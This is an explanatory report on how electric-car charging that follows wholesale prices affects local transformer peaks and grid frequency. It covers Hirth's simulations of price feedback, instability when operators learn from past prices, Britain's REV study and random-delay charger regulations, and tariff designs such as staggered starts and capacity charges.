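Most simulated rebound peaks arise because every car waits for the same cheap hour, and in nearly all of the simulations that hour stays cheap however many cars charge in it. In a real wholesale market, the added demand would raise the price in that hour, and some of the cars would then do better to charge at another time. The evidence on this reaction comes from research on electricity markets and the grid, and none of it includes operators that compete for drivers. "Price" here means the wholesale price of power, not the price at the charger.

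Economists call prices exogenous when the charging cannot change them, and endogenous when it can. For a single street, exogenous prices are a harmless assumption, because fifty cars do not move a national market. Millions of cars do. Hirth fitted a simple formula to German prices in 2025:

price = 0.0018 × *R*³ + a remainder

Here *R* is the residual load in gigawatts (GW), which is the national demand that wind and solar power do not cover. The price is in euros per megawatt-hour (MWh), and the remainder stands for everything else that moved the price in that hour. Without the remainder, a residual load of 30 GW gives a price of €49. Another 10 GW of charging raises the residual load to 40 GW and the price to €115, so the hour is no longer cheap.

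### The same cars under fixed and reacting prices

Hirth simulated 100 German single-family homes behind one transformer for a year to find out how much the assumption of fixed prices matters. Half the homes have solar panels, one in five has a heat pump, and one in five has an electric car that charges without regard to price. The homes' combined peak load, averaged over the 1% of hours with the highest load, is 143 kW.

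Hirth then added up to 50 more cars, each with a 60 kWh battery and an 11 kW charger. Their software is given the hourly prices a month ahead and minimises the household's bill, and the cars can also sell power back. To model how prices react, Hirth assumed that 190,000 identical networks, enough for all of Germany's one- and two-family houses, do the same, which makes up to 9.5 million cars. The model then searches for hourly prices and charging schedules that are consistent with each other.

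With 50 added cars, the peak rises by 260% if prices stay fixed and by 5% if they react. Both figures are adjusted for the 18% more electricity that the homes now use, so a peak that grew by 18% would count as no increase. This adjustment is sensible for judging the network's cost per kilowatt-hour, but the transformer has to carry the whole load. Without the adjustment, the peak is about 607 kW with fixed prices and 177 kW with reacting ones. *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026), a companion paper on home batteries, gives increases of 324% and 24% for what appears to be the same comparison.

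The price reaction lowers the peak because cars charge at lower power over more hours and their charging schedules become less alike. Narrower price gaps make reselling power less profitable, so the share of charged energy that the cars resell falls from more than two thirds to about half. Driving habits and solar panels, which differ from house to house, then have more influence on when each car charges.

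The resale also explains much of the 260% rise. When Hirth allowed the cars only to charge, the peak rose by 119% when prices were fixed and fell by 6% when prices reacted. When each car was plugged in on only three days a week, the peak rose by 93% and fell by 9%, respectively. In both cases the price reaction still removes the new peak, though that peak is smaller to begin with.

### How the fleet fills the dip

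In an equilibrium of this market, no car can save money by moving its charging to another hour. The price must therefore be the same in every hour when the fleet charges at less than full power. Since the price depends on the residual load, the residual load must also be level across those hours, so the fleet's charging roughly fills the night-time dip in demand.

In the battery paper, Hirth turns this into a formula for the charging peak. Suppose the residual load falls steadily by *r* gigawatts per hour to its lowest point and then rises again at the same rate. The charging fills a triangle with height *D* and width 2*D*/*r*. The area of the triangle is the energy *E* that the fleet takes in, so *E* = *D*²/*r*, and

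*D* = √(*rE*)

On the December night that Hirth uses as a test, *r* was 3.9 GW per hour, and the country's simulated batteries could take in 76 GWh. The formula gives a national charging peak of 17 GW, with charging spread over almost nine hours. That peak is 91 kW for each of the 190,000 networks. The houses on each network draw 68 kW at that hour, so the total is 159 kW, below the old winter-evening peak of 169 kW. The full simulation gave 163 kW. At full power, the 50 batteries on each network would have drawn 200 kW alone. Over the whole year, the batteries raised the peak by 83% when prices were fixed and lowered it by 6% when prices reacted.

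The formula does not include the equipment's power rating, which is consistent with the results for cars. Doubling their charging power to 22 kW raised the increase in the peak from 260% to 549% under fixed prices, but only from 5% to 8% when prices reacted. The peak also grows only with the square root of the energy, because a larger fleet charges for longer as well as drawing more power.

### Where the damping weakens

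The price reacts to charging across the whole country, while a transformer carries the charging of one street. If only half of the networks have such fleets, the national charging peak falls by a factor of about 1.4, but each fleet's share of it doubles, so the local charging peak rises by about 41%. If only a quarter have them, the local peak doubles. In the car simulation, the total peak rose by 42% with fleets in half of the networks and by 78% with fleets in a quarter, compared with 5% when the fleets were not concentrated in this way. Early adopters tend to live near each other. The overloaded Danish substation, for instance, serves an area with far more electric cars than most.

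Wind and solar power weaken the damping for a different reason. Hirth's price curve is steep when the residual load is high and almost flat when it is near zero. On a night when wind covers all national demand, 10 GW of charging raises the price by less than €2, compared with €67 in the earlier example. The remainder in the formula then largely determines which hour is cheapest, and many cars can charge in that hour with little effect on its price. The local peak rose by 23% with another 50 TWh of wind power a year, and by 43% in a 2035 system with much more wind, solar power and demand.

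The increase also depends on the household load profiles. The 5% result uses synthetic ones. When Hirth replaced them with measured profiles, which have a sharper evening peak, the increase was 41% for Zurich and 27% for Lucerne. An ordinary street with an average number of cars could therefore see an increase well above 5%, though still far below the 330% or more that the same profiles produced under fixed prices.

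### Four other models with reacting prices

Only four of the 38 simulations in Hirth's review let the wholesale price, or a local price in its place, react to the charging. According to Hirth's summary, Verzijlbergh and colleagues modelled 500 cars on a Dutch cable that serves 1,000 households. Charging at the lowest cost raised the cable's peak by 47% when the country had 15 GW of wind power, but created no new peak when it had 2 GW. Charging on arrival would have raised the peak by 35%, so with 15 GW of wind, charging at the lowest cost made the peak only about 9% higher than charging on arrival would have.

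Salah and colleagues studied 49 Swiss substations with a load forecast for 2040. Here too the result depended on the share of renewable power. Charging that followed the spot price caused fewer overloads than charging on a flat tariff when that share was low, and more when it was medium or high. Counting overloads is a harsh measure because the forecast load was already close to the limit at some substations, where a small increase was enough to count as an overload.

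Flath and Gottwalt found the largest effect, in a small network of 900 households with cars and wind power. When they set the price in advance according to the local wind, the peak in power drawn from outside the network was about eleven times as high as under a flat tariff. When they updated the price after each car had chosen its charging hours, the peak fell well below the flat-tariff level. This price followed the network's own load, so it rose exactly when that network was crowded, which a national price does not do. The cars also chose one after another, so each faced a price that already reflected the earlier choices.

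Lilienkamp, Namockel and Ruhnau (2025), in *Flexibility in electricity wholesale markets and distribution grids*, combined a model of the European power market with 16,191 representative German networks. For 2030 they assumed 15 million electric cars, which could charge but not sell power back. The national charging peak was 75% higher with fixed prices than with reacting ones. The reaction left plenty of crowding, however. Following the price still added up to 40 GW of charging in single hours, whereas the whole fleet peaked at about 12 GW when cars charged on arrival. To respect the limits of the transformers, up to 7.8 GW of charging had to move to other hours. If drivers accepted leaving home with a less full battery, the figure rose to 41.2 GW, because the cars had more freedom to chase low prices. (Some of this shifting served to use local solar power that the network could not have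 exported, so not all of it is a cure for overloads.)

The two models may disagree less than it seems, even though this result sounds much worse than a 5% increase. Hirth's fleet also reached about half of its full charging power at times, which would be about 50 GW nationally. Many of those hours are presumably sunny, when solar panels on the same street supply much of the power and the transformer has spare capacity. Lilienkamp and colleagues also let transformers differ in spare capacity, so their weakest networks have problems that an average network avoids.

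### Correct prices and crowded hours

The 5% is an equilibrium result. Hirth computed prices and schedules that fit each other and did not simulate how companies would find them. The main assumption is that electricity retailers correctly predict how all the cars will respond.

Retailers have to predict charging demand because they bid for power before the software decides when to charge. They bid in an auction on the day before delivery, which sets a price for each hour. They then pass these prices on to their customers, and the software uses them to choose when to charge. By then the day-ahead price is fixed, so charging affects it only through what the retailers expected when they bid.

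Hirth gives good reasons why retailers would learn to anticipate how price-responsive cars behave. A retailer that buys too little energy for a cheap hour has to make up the shortfall later, often at a higher price. It can avoid this by bidding for more energy at lower prices. If retailers don't, trading firms can spot the pattern and profit from buying ahead of it. But Hirth also mentions anecdotal evidence that today's retailers do not anticipate the cars' behavior, a mistake that still costs them little because few such cars are on the road.

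Even a perfect price prediction can produce a peak. Suppose the equilibrium has five equally cheap hours, with 10 GW of charging in each. A program that uses only the price cannot distinguish between them. If every program picks the earliest of the cheapest hours, all 50 GW arrives in the first hour. The price was correct for the retailers' planned schedule, but it did not make the programs follow that schedule.

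The 75% figure from Lilienkamp and colleagues comes from something close to a test of this. They took the prices that had emerged from the run with reacting prices, held them fixed, let the cars choose again, and got the higher peak. In some places several consecutive hours had the same low price, and the model's choice between them was arbitrary. In others a single hour was slightly cheaper, and the cars concentrated their charging in it. Publishing the equilibrium price is therefore not enough to produce the equilibrium load.

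Differences between cars help, because if each battery has its own best schedule, for example because fast charging wears it out more, the price does determine when it charges. A contract that lets the retailer control the charging avoids the problem altogether, as Hirth points out, because the retailer can carry out the schedule it bid for. A charging-point operator that buys power on the wholesale market and controls its chargers can do the same. It also pays for its own forecasting errors, whereas for a household on a real-time tariff, the supplier pays.

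### What happens when everyone goes by last night's price

Operators may not be able to predict the equilibrium, and may instead learn from experience. In the simplest case, they all plan tonight's charging from last night's price. Let *e* be the difference between the actual charging in some hour and its equilibrium level. If the price rises by *k* for each extra unit of load, it ends up *ke* too high. If operators reduce their load by *b* for each unit of price, the difference on the next night is

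*e*(next) = −*bk* × *e*

The minus sign means that too much charging on one night leads to too little on the next. The size of *bk* determines whether the errors shrink.

Near a residual load of 30 GW, Hirth's price formula gives a *k* of about €5 per MWh for each gigawatt. Suppose equilibrium charging in the hour is 10 GW, but the cars draw 14 GW on the first night. The price is then €20 per MWh above its equilibrium level. If operators respond with *b* = 0.1 GW per euro, they cut charging to 2 GW below equilibrium, and *bk* is 0.5. With *b* = 0.3, they cut it to 6 GW below, and *bk* is 1.5. The table shows charging in gigawatts over six nights for a fleet that can draw at most 20 GW.

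| Night | *bk* = 0.5 | *bk* = 1.5 | *bk* = 1.5, moving half-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 11 | 19 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 10.3 | 20 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 9.9 | 0 | 10.0 |

Charging settles under the weaker price response, but under the stronger one the swings grow until they reach the limits of the fleet. Charging in that hour then alternates each night between zero and the fleet's maximum. The average over the last two nights is still 10 GW, so a monthly average would look like the equilibrium, but every other night the transformers must carry twice that load.

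In the last column, operators move only halfway from last night's charging level to the level they would choose in response to last night's price. Half of the old error remains, and the response adds half of −1.5 times that error, so the multiplier is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. The market, which previously swung between empty and full, now settles within a few nights.

Moving half-way can still be too large a step. If operators move a share *w* of the way, the multiplier is 1 − *w*(1 + *bk*), and the charging settles only if *w* is smaller than 2/(1 + *bk*). At a *bk* of 1.5, *w* must be below 80%. At a *bk* of 10, it must be below about 18%, and moving half-way would make each error four and a half times as large as the one before.

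Values that high are quite plausible. With a *k* of 5, the dividing line of *bk* = 1 is reached when charging changes by 0.2 GW for every euro per MWh. That is about 18,000 cars at 11 kW, or roughly one in 500 of Hirth's fleet, reacting to a price difference of a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. Software that always picks the cheapest hour reacts far more strongly. The estimate is rough, since power stations and large batteries also adjust and no serious company would forecast from a single night. But it suggests that a fleet of cars charging at the cheapest times would be unstable if operators learned in this way.

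A steep price curve thus has two opposing effects. In equilibrium, it helps keep cars from crowding into one hour. In Hirth's simulation, doubling the steepness turned the 5% increase into a 2% decrease, and halving it produced an 18% increase. But a steep curve also means a large *k*, which makes operators who look backwards overshoot.

### Two results from control theory

Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011) analysed this loop for a whole power market in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*. In their model, the market operator resets the price every few minutes. It knows what power costs to produce but not how consumers will respond, so it assumes that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last one. Consumers adjust their demand to the new price, and the operator uses that demand to set the next price. The equations are the same if consumers learn the price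 only after using the power and expect it to equal the last price, but the consumers then bear the risk of a wrong guess.

Roozbehani and colleagues test for stability by comparing two elasticities, the percentage changes in demand and in supply that follow a 1% change in price. Near the equilibrium, where supply equals demand, the ratio of the two is *bk*. They proved that the market settles if the ratio stays below one at every price, but it may also settle if the ratio goes higher. In one of their examples, the ratio reaches 2 at some prices and the market is still stable because part of the demand does not react to the price.

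A stable market can still be volatile. In the model, small random shocks disturb demand, and the upper bound on the resulting volatility is proportional to 1/(1 − *θ*), where *θ* is the highest value of the ratio. The bound is five times as high at a ratio of 0.9 as at 0.5. In a simulated day in which nearly all demand reacted to the price, prices were 51 times as volatile as without real-time pricing. In a milder case, with 70% of the original fixed demand kept, the volatility of demand rose 2.3-fold. Real-time pricing is therefore unlikely to cause trouble when only a small part of the population uses it, but the risk grows as more consumers join.

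Roozbehani and colleagues also tried forecasts that combine several past intervals, similar to the half-way rule. These forecasts could damp small disturbances up to a ratio of about 3, but once the ratio exceeded 1.05, none of them stabilised the market from every starting point in the simulations. The table above uses straight lines for the price and the response, so it probably overstates how reliable half-way updating would be after a large shock.

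In the model, demand that a high price drives away does not come back later, whereas a car that skips one hour still has to charge by morning and will add to demand in another hour. The model also gives consumers no way to bid. In a European day-ahead auction, retailers can state in advance how much they would buy at each price. If those bids include the cars' response to price, the auction can balance supply and demand in a single calculation, without nights of trial and error.

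The oscillating schedules that Ma, Callaway and Hiskens described have the same cause. A tiny price difference could move all of a vehicle's charging, so *b* was effectively enormous. A simplified version of their penalty for deviating from the average schedule, *δ* times the square of the deviation, shows why it works. A vehicle moves charging to a cheaper hour only until the saving no longer covers the extra penalty, so a larger *δ* means a smaller *b*. Each vehicle also starts from the last round's average, which changes the multiplier from −*bk* to 1 − *bk*. When *bk* is 1.5, the multiplier is −0.5 and the schedules converge. If all the vehicles are alike, they all end up on the average schedule and the penalty is zero.

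Those vehicles settled their schedules in advance, so overshooting only used some computing time. When operators learn from experience, each round is a night of actual charging, and any overshoot loads the transformers.

### Whether separate operators would settle

No study in this literature has modelled rival learning operators in a market where prices react, so the answer has to be inferred from separate results. An operator's learning rate plays much the same role as the share *w*. If all operators move a tenth of the way each night, the charging settles for any *bk* below 19. The total moves by about the same amount if a random tenth of operators fully revise their plans each night and the rest stay put. Randomness helps here much as the coin toss did for the two operators who kept choosing the same hour.

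Operators can also gain by breaking the pattern. In the unstable case in the table, the price of the hour differs by €100 per MWh (10 cents per kWh) between full and empty nights. An operator that notices this can charge in that hour on nights when the others avoid it, saving €4 on a 40 kWh charge. Its charging also makes the swing smaller. Hirth makes the same argument about trading firms, and it is probably the best reason to think that large, regular swings would not last.

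The argument is weaker if the operators all notice the empty nights at once, as they may if they use the same supplier's software. They would then fill them together, like a single operator with a *w* of 1.

Even if demand settled nationally, local feeders could still be overloaded. An operator that doubles its load on a crowded feeder sees no change in the wholesale price, so its program cannot learn from that price that the local transformer is full.

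## Sudden load changes and grid frequency

A wholesale market balances supply and demand over a period such as an hour or half an hour, but the grid has to balance them every second. Even if prices have spread charging sensibly across the night, demand can jump at the start of a half hour when all the chargers scheduled for it start in the first second. The research on these jumps is about the grid, mostly Britain's, and none of it includes competing operators that learn.

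### Inertia

Cables store almost no energy, so power stations have to generate electricity at the moment someone uses it. If load suddenly exceeds generation, the missing energy comes at first from the generators' spinning rotors. These turn in step with the grid and slow down as they give up energy, which lowers the frequency. If load suddenly disappears, they speed up and the frequency rises.

The more energy the rotors hold, the more slowly the frequency changes, a resistance that engineers call inertia. Ofgem's *FRCR 2025 Authority Decision* (2025), a ruling by Britain's energy regulator, explains the unit, the GVA.s, as a measure of the energy stored in rotating machinery. One GVA.s is roughly a gigawatt for one second. A rotor's energy grows with the square of its speed, so a 1% fall in frequency releases about 2% of it. The frequency therefore begins to change, in hertz per second,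 at a rate of

Δ*P* × *f*₀ / (2*E*)

where Δ*P* is the sudden power step in gigawatts, *f*₀ the normal frequency of 50 Hz, and *E* the stored energy in GVA.s.

The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's grid, keeps the grid's stored energy, or inertia, above a minimum. In May, Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026) approved lowering that minimum from 120 GVA.s to 110 and then to 102. NESO plans to try lower inertia for at least ten weeks and review the results before the second cut.

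| Sudden step | Initial rate at 120 GVA.s | Initial rate at 102 GVA.s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 GW | 0.08 Hz per second | 0.10 Hz per second |
| 1.7 GW | 0.35 Hz per second | 0.42 Hz per second |
| 3.6 GW | 0.75 Hz per second | 0.88 Hz per second |

NESO aims to keep the frequency between 49.2 and 50.5 Hz when a single large unit fails. With 102 GVA.s of inertia, a sudden 1.7 GW shortfall would take the frequency from 50 to 49.2 Hz in about two seconds if nothing responded. Batteries under contract respond within about a second, so this calculation describes only the first moments. These batteries are also the reason NESO can manage with less inertia.

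A failure on 16 May 2022 gives a rough check on the formula. Two interconnectors, the cables that link Britain to neighbouring grids, suddenly stopped exporting 1,481 MW. The frequency rose by up to 0.202 Hz per second, according to National Grid ESO's *Resilient Electric Vehicle Charging “REV”* (2022). By the formula, the grid then had about 183 GVA.s of inertia, which is plausible because the minimum at the time was 140 GVA.s.

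A fast change in frequency can also make other equipment switch off. Small generators disconnect when the frequency changes by more than 1 Hz per second for half a second. Reaching that rate nationally would take a sudden load change of 4.8 GW when system inertia is 120 GVA.s, or 4.1 GW when it is 102 GVA.s, but frequency changes faster in some regions than the national average. On 9 August 2019, when more than a million customers lost power, about 500 MW of small generators switched off during the disturbance, including 350 MW whose limit was still 0.125 Hz per second and which switched off for that reason.

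Electric cars add load without adding inertia. Sygensys cites an estimate that motors and other loads supply about a fifth of Britain's inertia. But many chargers draw the same power at any frequency from 45 to 65 Hz, so they do nothing to slow a fall in frequency. NESO is buying some replacement inertia. *NESO announces new battery and stability deals targeting $11bn saving* (Pattanaik, 2026) reports contracts for six synchronous condensers, which are spinning machines that add inertia without generating power, and two batteries that support the grid electronically.

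NESO calculated that at 120 GVA.s the frequency would fall below 49.2 Hz about once in 7.3 years, and that 200 MW more of fast response would reduce this to once in 23 years. Ofgem reports that the extra response would only keep the risk at 102 GVA.s equal to the old risk, which is hard to reconcile with the once-in-23-years figure. In an independent assessment, *Review of NESO’s frequency containment provisions and the Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025*, Bell (2026) found that NESO had considered a reasonable set of factors but had not presented its evidence clearly enough. He also recommended a deeper analysis of behaviour linked to smart tariffs, so these risk figures probably don't cover synchronised charging well.

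### Steps, ramps and oscillations

National Grid ESO, NESO's predecessor, paid for the main British study of this risk. The project, Resilient Electric Vehicle Charging (REV), ran from July 2021 to December 2022 and cost £350,000, according to NESO's *Resilient Electric Vehicle charging (REV)*. Sygensys carried it out and wrote both of its main reports. The project's workshops produced a list of over 100 possible problems, according to National Grid ESO's *NIA Project Close Down Report Document* (2023), and the team kept those that were technically plausible and large enough to matter. Three of the resulting categories describe how the load itself changes.

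A step is a load change in which many chargers switch on or off within ten seconds. The simplest cause is a tariff that becomes cheap at a fixed time. Internet-connected chargers usually keep time to within a second, whereas clocks set by hand can be minutes apart, which spreads the load. An aggregator can also cause a step by sending one instruction to tens of thousands of cars.

Voltage dips can also cause sudden changes in load. When Sygensys tested one home charging system, an interruption of a tenth of a second stopped it until someone reset it by hand. Other systems may behave differently, but equipment with similar electronics has tripped together on a large scale. In Texas in May 2021, a fault at one power station lasted only three cycles of the alternating current, yet solar farms up to 200 miles away cut their output by more than 1,100 MW in total.

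Ramps take from ten seconds to several minutes. A ramp might start when a storm warning prompts thousands of drivers to charge early, or when an aggregator's server fails. Many chargers start charging immediately if they lose contact with their control system, which suits the driver but adds load when nobody is coordinating it.

In an oscillation, chargers switch on and off repeatedly. A few early users of smart charging have seen this at home. The aggregator starts charging the car, the house's controller stops it to avoid overloading the supply, and the aggregator starts it again. In one house this mostly wears out the switch. Many chargers would have to switch in the same rhythm to disturb the national frequency, and Sygensys reports no case of that.

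Britain's official scenarios from 2021 included between 12 and 26 million electric vehicles in 2035. Sygensys estimates that if 2% of their chargers switched on together at 7 kW each, the load would jump by 1.7 to 3.6 GW. It calls this significantly more severe than the 2019 incident, but the lower end of the range is slightly less than the roughly 1.9 GW of generation that Britain lost that day. The 2% is illustrative, and nobody has estimated how likely that many chargers are to switch together.

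### Measured steps and simulated failures

Britain's grid already shows small steps in frequency when tariffs change. A recording from 2 December 2021 shows a frequency disturbance at 00:30, when the cheap rate on a popular electric-car tariff began. Sygensys warns that the timing doesn't prove the tariff caused the disturbance.

The project's second report gives fuller measurements for 18 March 2022. Demand jumped by at least 253 MW at midnight and by 404 MW at 00:30, and grid frequency changed by about 0.1 Hz each time. The control room had ordered 325 MW of balancing actions that appear to have been timed for these jumps. A change of this size is harmless in itself, but the control room has to pay for generation that can react quickly.

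Cars alone would have needed about 58,000 home chargers to cause the larger jump. National Grid ESO says cars were not the only cause, and the older Economy 7 night tariff, used mainly for storage heaters, had long produced a sharp rise in demand at 00:30. The measurements therefore show that shared switching times can change the national frequency, but not how much of the change cars caused.

The simulations are further from everyday charging. In one, researchers modelled the whole British transmission system and gave several 100 MW wind farms and a battery site unusually sensitive protection, to imitate cars that feed power back to the grid. When the researchers removed 500 MW of supply, these sites tripped one after another around the country, starting with one that was not close to the original fault. The researchers chose the low threshold to make the sequence visible, so the result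 shows how a cascade could spread but not how likely one is. The initial disturbance was also a loss of generation rather than chargers reacting to a tariff.

Some readers of the first report said it exaggerated, and others asked why Norway, with so many electric cars, had not had these problems. National Grid ESO answers that Norwegian homes already use a lot of electricity for heating, so the network is stronger and a car adds relatively little. Hydropower also gives Norway plenty of inertia. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means the British warnings don't apply to every country. Continental Europe, for example, shares one much larger grid, where the same sudden change in load would change the frequency far more slowly.

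A shared rule can cause a dangerously sudden change in power even on a grid as large as Europe's. Germany once required solar inverters to shut down as soon as the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This made sense when there were few panels, but once they supplied several gigawatts, the rule could have removed more generation at once than all of Europe held in reserve for such a loss. The inverters would have shut down together without any communication between operators, because they all used the same threshold.

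### Ten minutes of random delay

Britain's main safeguard against sudden load changes is a random delay. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require chargers to wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before they respond, unless an exception applies. The rules came into force in England, Wales and Scotland on 30 June 2022. Chargers must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be changed remotely, so the delay could be lengthened without replacing the chargers.

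If 243,000 home chargers all received a signal at 00:30 and started immediately, they would add 1.7 GW at once. With random delays of up to ten minutes, about a tenth of them would start each minute, and the load would rise by about 170 MW a minute. The control room would then have time to bring in generation. Even if nothing responded for the first ten seconds, the frequency would fall by only about 0.03 Hz with system inertia of 120 GVA.s.

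Whether a ramp is manageable depends on its speed. The table compares three scenarios with ramps that have occurred on the British grid.

| Change | Speed in MW per minute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest morning rise in demand | about 170 | observed |
| Three interconnectors changing together | up to 275 | observed |
| 1.7 GW of charging over ten minutes | 170 | scenario |
| 3.6 GW of charging over ten minutes | 360 | scenario |
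| 20 GW of charging over ten minutes | 2,000 | scenario |

The 1.7 GW ramp is no faster than a steep rise in demand on a winter morning, which the control room can forecast and prepare for. The 3.6 GW ramp could cause problems, since a combined change of about 2,050 MW in interconnector flows pushed the frequency just outside its normal operating limits. The last scenario assumes that every car in a forecast unmanaged peak waits for the same cheap period. Even with a random delay of up to 30 minutes, the ramp would be about 670 MW a minute. The delay also would not relieve an overloaded local transformer, because all the cars would be charging by the end of it.

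The duty covers chargers for homes and workplaces but not public ones, according to We Power Your Car's *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 Explained*. This exemption probably matters little for sudden load changes, because drivers plug in at public sites at different times and want to start charging immediately. Drivers at home can override the delay. The delay also doesn't apply when the car's own timer controls the charging, since the charger can't make the car wait or prevent it from stopping.

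A more important exemption covers demand-side response, in which an aggregator or network company changes the charging to help the grid. According to *Smart charge point regulations explained*, a guide by the charger manufacturer myenergi, chargers providing this service are excluded from the ten-minute delay. They need the exemption because a battery that has to react to a power-station failure within a second cannot wait ten minutes. But a single instruction to a very large fleet is also one of the most likely causes of a step change in load.

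The rules may themselves create some ramps, because they define weekday peak hours as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m., and Sygensys expects demand to jump when these periods end. It also notes that the government based the ten minutes on what drivers would accept as well as what the grid needs. The government's legislation website carries only the original text of the regulations, so they may have been amended since. The REV team has passed its findings to the officials considering future versions.

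### How many operators it would take

The number of companies matters less than how much load responds to the same signal. A change of 0.4 GW, about the size of the larger jump in March 2022, takes 57,000 home chargers at 7 kW or 2,700 fast chargers at 150 kW. A change of 1.7 GW takes 243,000 home chargers or 11,300 fast chargers. If each operator had 10,000 home chargers ready to start, six operators could cause the 0.4 GW change and 25 could cause the 1.7 GW change. A single aggregator with 243,000 waiting cars could cause the 1.7 GW change alone, but it would need about a million customers if only a quarter of them plugged in on a given night.

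Competition alone is unlikely to make 25 operators start charging within seconds of each other. If each started charging its cars at a random moment within the same hour every night, any given pair would start within ten seconds of each other about once in 180 nights, and all 25 practically never would. If they instead all follow a tariff that becomes cheap at 00:30, and nothing delays their chargers, they start together every night.

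Learning could still contribute to sudden load changes, because programs that compete for cheap power may all settle on the same half hour, as the simulated operators did with the same cheap hour. If each program then starts charging at the beginning of its chosen period, synchronized clocks would make them all start within the same second. Price competition at public chargers is less likely to cause a sudden load change, because drivers need minutes to notice a lower price and reach the site. Staggered tariffs or random delays can spread out the starting times without changing what the programs learn.

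Shared software is riskier because it can synchronise companies that chose different tariffs. One faulty update or revised forecast could change charging for all of a software supplier's customers at once. For example, if all 150,000 chargers on Driivz's software drew 7 kW, the total would be about 1 GW. However, these chargers are spread over many grids, and only some are in use at any moment.

Britain's security standard focuses on failures of power stations, lines and other electrical equipment. National Grid ESO recommended in 2022 that the industry consider extending it to "digital contingencies", such as the failure of an internet provider or an aggregator's computer system.

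## Tariffs, capacity limits and local prices

A random delay of ten minutes softens a jump in national demand, but the DSO has to move charging by hours to relieve a heavily loaded transformer. It can stagger the start of cheap periods, add a fee for high consumption, limit the power that each customer draws, or set a price that depends on the local load. A self-interested operator will respond with the cheapest schedule that still fills its customers' batteries, and that schedule may create a new peak at another hour. Hirth argues that most networks need such measures less than the literature suggests, because wholesale prices react to charging, but he makes an exception for streets with far more electric cars than average.

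Almost all the evidence comes from grid research that does not model learning by rival operators. The main exception is a simulation of competing charging stations that pay local prices.

### Staggered and random starts

The simplest remedy is to keep the tariff and change when cars start charging. Hirth's review includes a simulation in which Jones and colleagues modelled ten American feeders with the number of electric cars expected in 2030. The expensive period ran from noon to 7 p.m. When cars started charging immediately, the peak on the residential feeder rose by 20% and came at 8 p.m. When they started at random times, the peak fell by 5%.

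Randomizing when charging starts neither costs nor saves an operator money under a time-of-use tariff, so someone has to require it or build it into the chargers. Under a real-time tariff, an operator that can turn off the randomization will do so to get the cheapest hour.

Random starts help less the longer the cars charge. Suppose thirty cars on the street with the 250 kVA transformer each need two and a half hours of charging in a six-hour cheap period. To finish in time, they must all start within the first three and a half hours. If their starts are spread evenly over that time, 2.5 ÷ 3.5, or 71%, of them are charging at the busiest moment. Those 21 or so cars, together with the houses' 80 kW, bring the load to 316 kW, which is well below the 410 kW of a joint start but still overloads the transformer. A scheduler that charged the cars in turn would need no more than 13 charging at once,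 for a total load of 223 kW. If each car needed only forty minutes, about an eighth of them would be charging at any moment, and random starts would work well.

Staggered tariffs give different groups of customers different cheap periods. Wu and colleagues tested them on the South Australian feeder where a shared time-of-use tariff had overloaded most of the transformers. According to Hirth's summary, staggered starting times avoided the overloads.

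The DSO needs to know roughly how long cars charge so that it can set the gaps between groups. If the thirty cars form three groups that start two and a half hours apart, only ten charge at once. If the groups start two hours apart, each group is still charging when the next begins, so twenty cars charge together for half an hour and bring the load to 300 kW. Staggering also fails if operators can choose their group. They would all pick the group whose cheap period contains the lowest wholesale prices, and the cars would charge together again.

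### Charges on high consumption

A DSO can also charge extra for drawing a lot of power at once. *Alternatieve nettarieven kunnen piekvraag sturen en netcongestie verminderen* (Dijkstra et al., ESB, 2025) describes a randomised trial of such a charge with 611 Dutch households that owned an electric car. The charge was 25 cents for every kilowatt-hour used above a limit of 5 kW, which ordinary household use rarely exceeds but a single 11 kW charger does. From November 2023 to March 2024, 181 households paid it at all hours, 183 paid it only between 5 p.m. and 2 a.m., and 247 did not pay it.

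The all-hours charge reduced consumption above the limit by 17 kWh a month, or about 16% of the 105 kWh average. (The article's text gives the reduction as 8%, which doesn't match its table.) A household's highest load of the week fell by about 0.8 kW. Some households probably charged their cars more slowly.

The evening charge lowered the average load in the priced hours by 0.29 kW, or 23%, and raised it by 0.18 kW in the other fifteen hours. Over the day, the two changes almost cancelled out. The load jumped after 2 a.m., when the charge ended, and the households' own peaks did not fall, because cars that had avoided the evening charged at full power later.

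According to Hirth's summary of the full study, the all-hours charge had no effect on the load of groups of ten households, although it looks like the better design. This can happen because a car that charges at 4 kW instead of 11 kW takes almost three times as long, so its charging overlaps with that of more neighbours. If the neighbours were already charging at different times, the longer overlap roughly offsets the lower power.

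The same fee might have a larger effect where software has synchronised the cars, though the trial didn't test this. If each of the hundred houses on the street draws 0.8 kW at midnight, a 5 kW limit leaves 4.2 kW for a car. Thirty cars charging at this power bring the street's total to 206 kW, and about forty could charge at once without exceeding the transformer's rating. An operator would exceed the limit only if doing so saved more than 25 cents per kWh, and wholesale prices seldom differ by that much within a night.

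The design of the trial may have weakened the response. Each household received a monthly budget for the charge, €50 under the all-hours version and €35 under the evening one, and kept whatever it didn't spend. It never had to pay more than its budget, so a household under the all-hours charge had no reason to hold back for the rest of the month once it had used 200 kWh above the limit. On the other hand, the participants were volunteers and were probably more attentive to their electricity use than most people. The effects disappeared soon after the charge ended, which suggests that households were responding to the money and had not formed new habits.

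Simulated households respond to tariffs more fully than real ones. In a Swedish model by Lundblad and colleagues, which Hirth's review also covers, electrifying every car raised the average local peak by 73% when charging followed the hourly price and by 51% when it followed recorded habits. The increase was only 10% when households also paid for their highest load of the month. The Swedish Electromobility Centre's *Tariff design can significantly influence peak power in low-voltage grids* reports Therese Lundblad's estimate that about 40,000 of Sweden's roughly 200,000 local transformers would need upgrading if nothing controlled the charging, but only 400 if the cars used the grid's capacity optimally. No tariff has been shown to achieve that best case.

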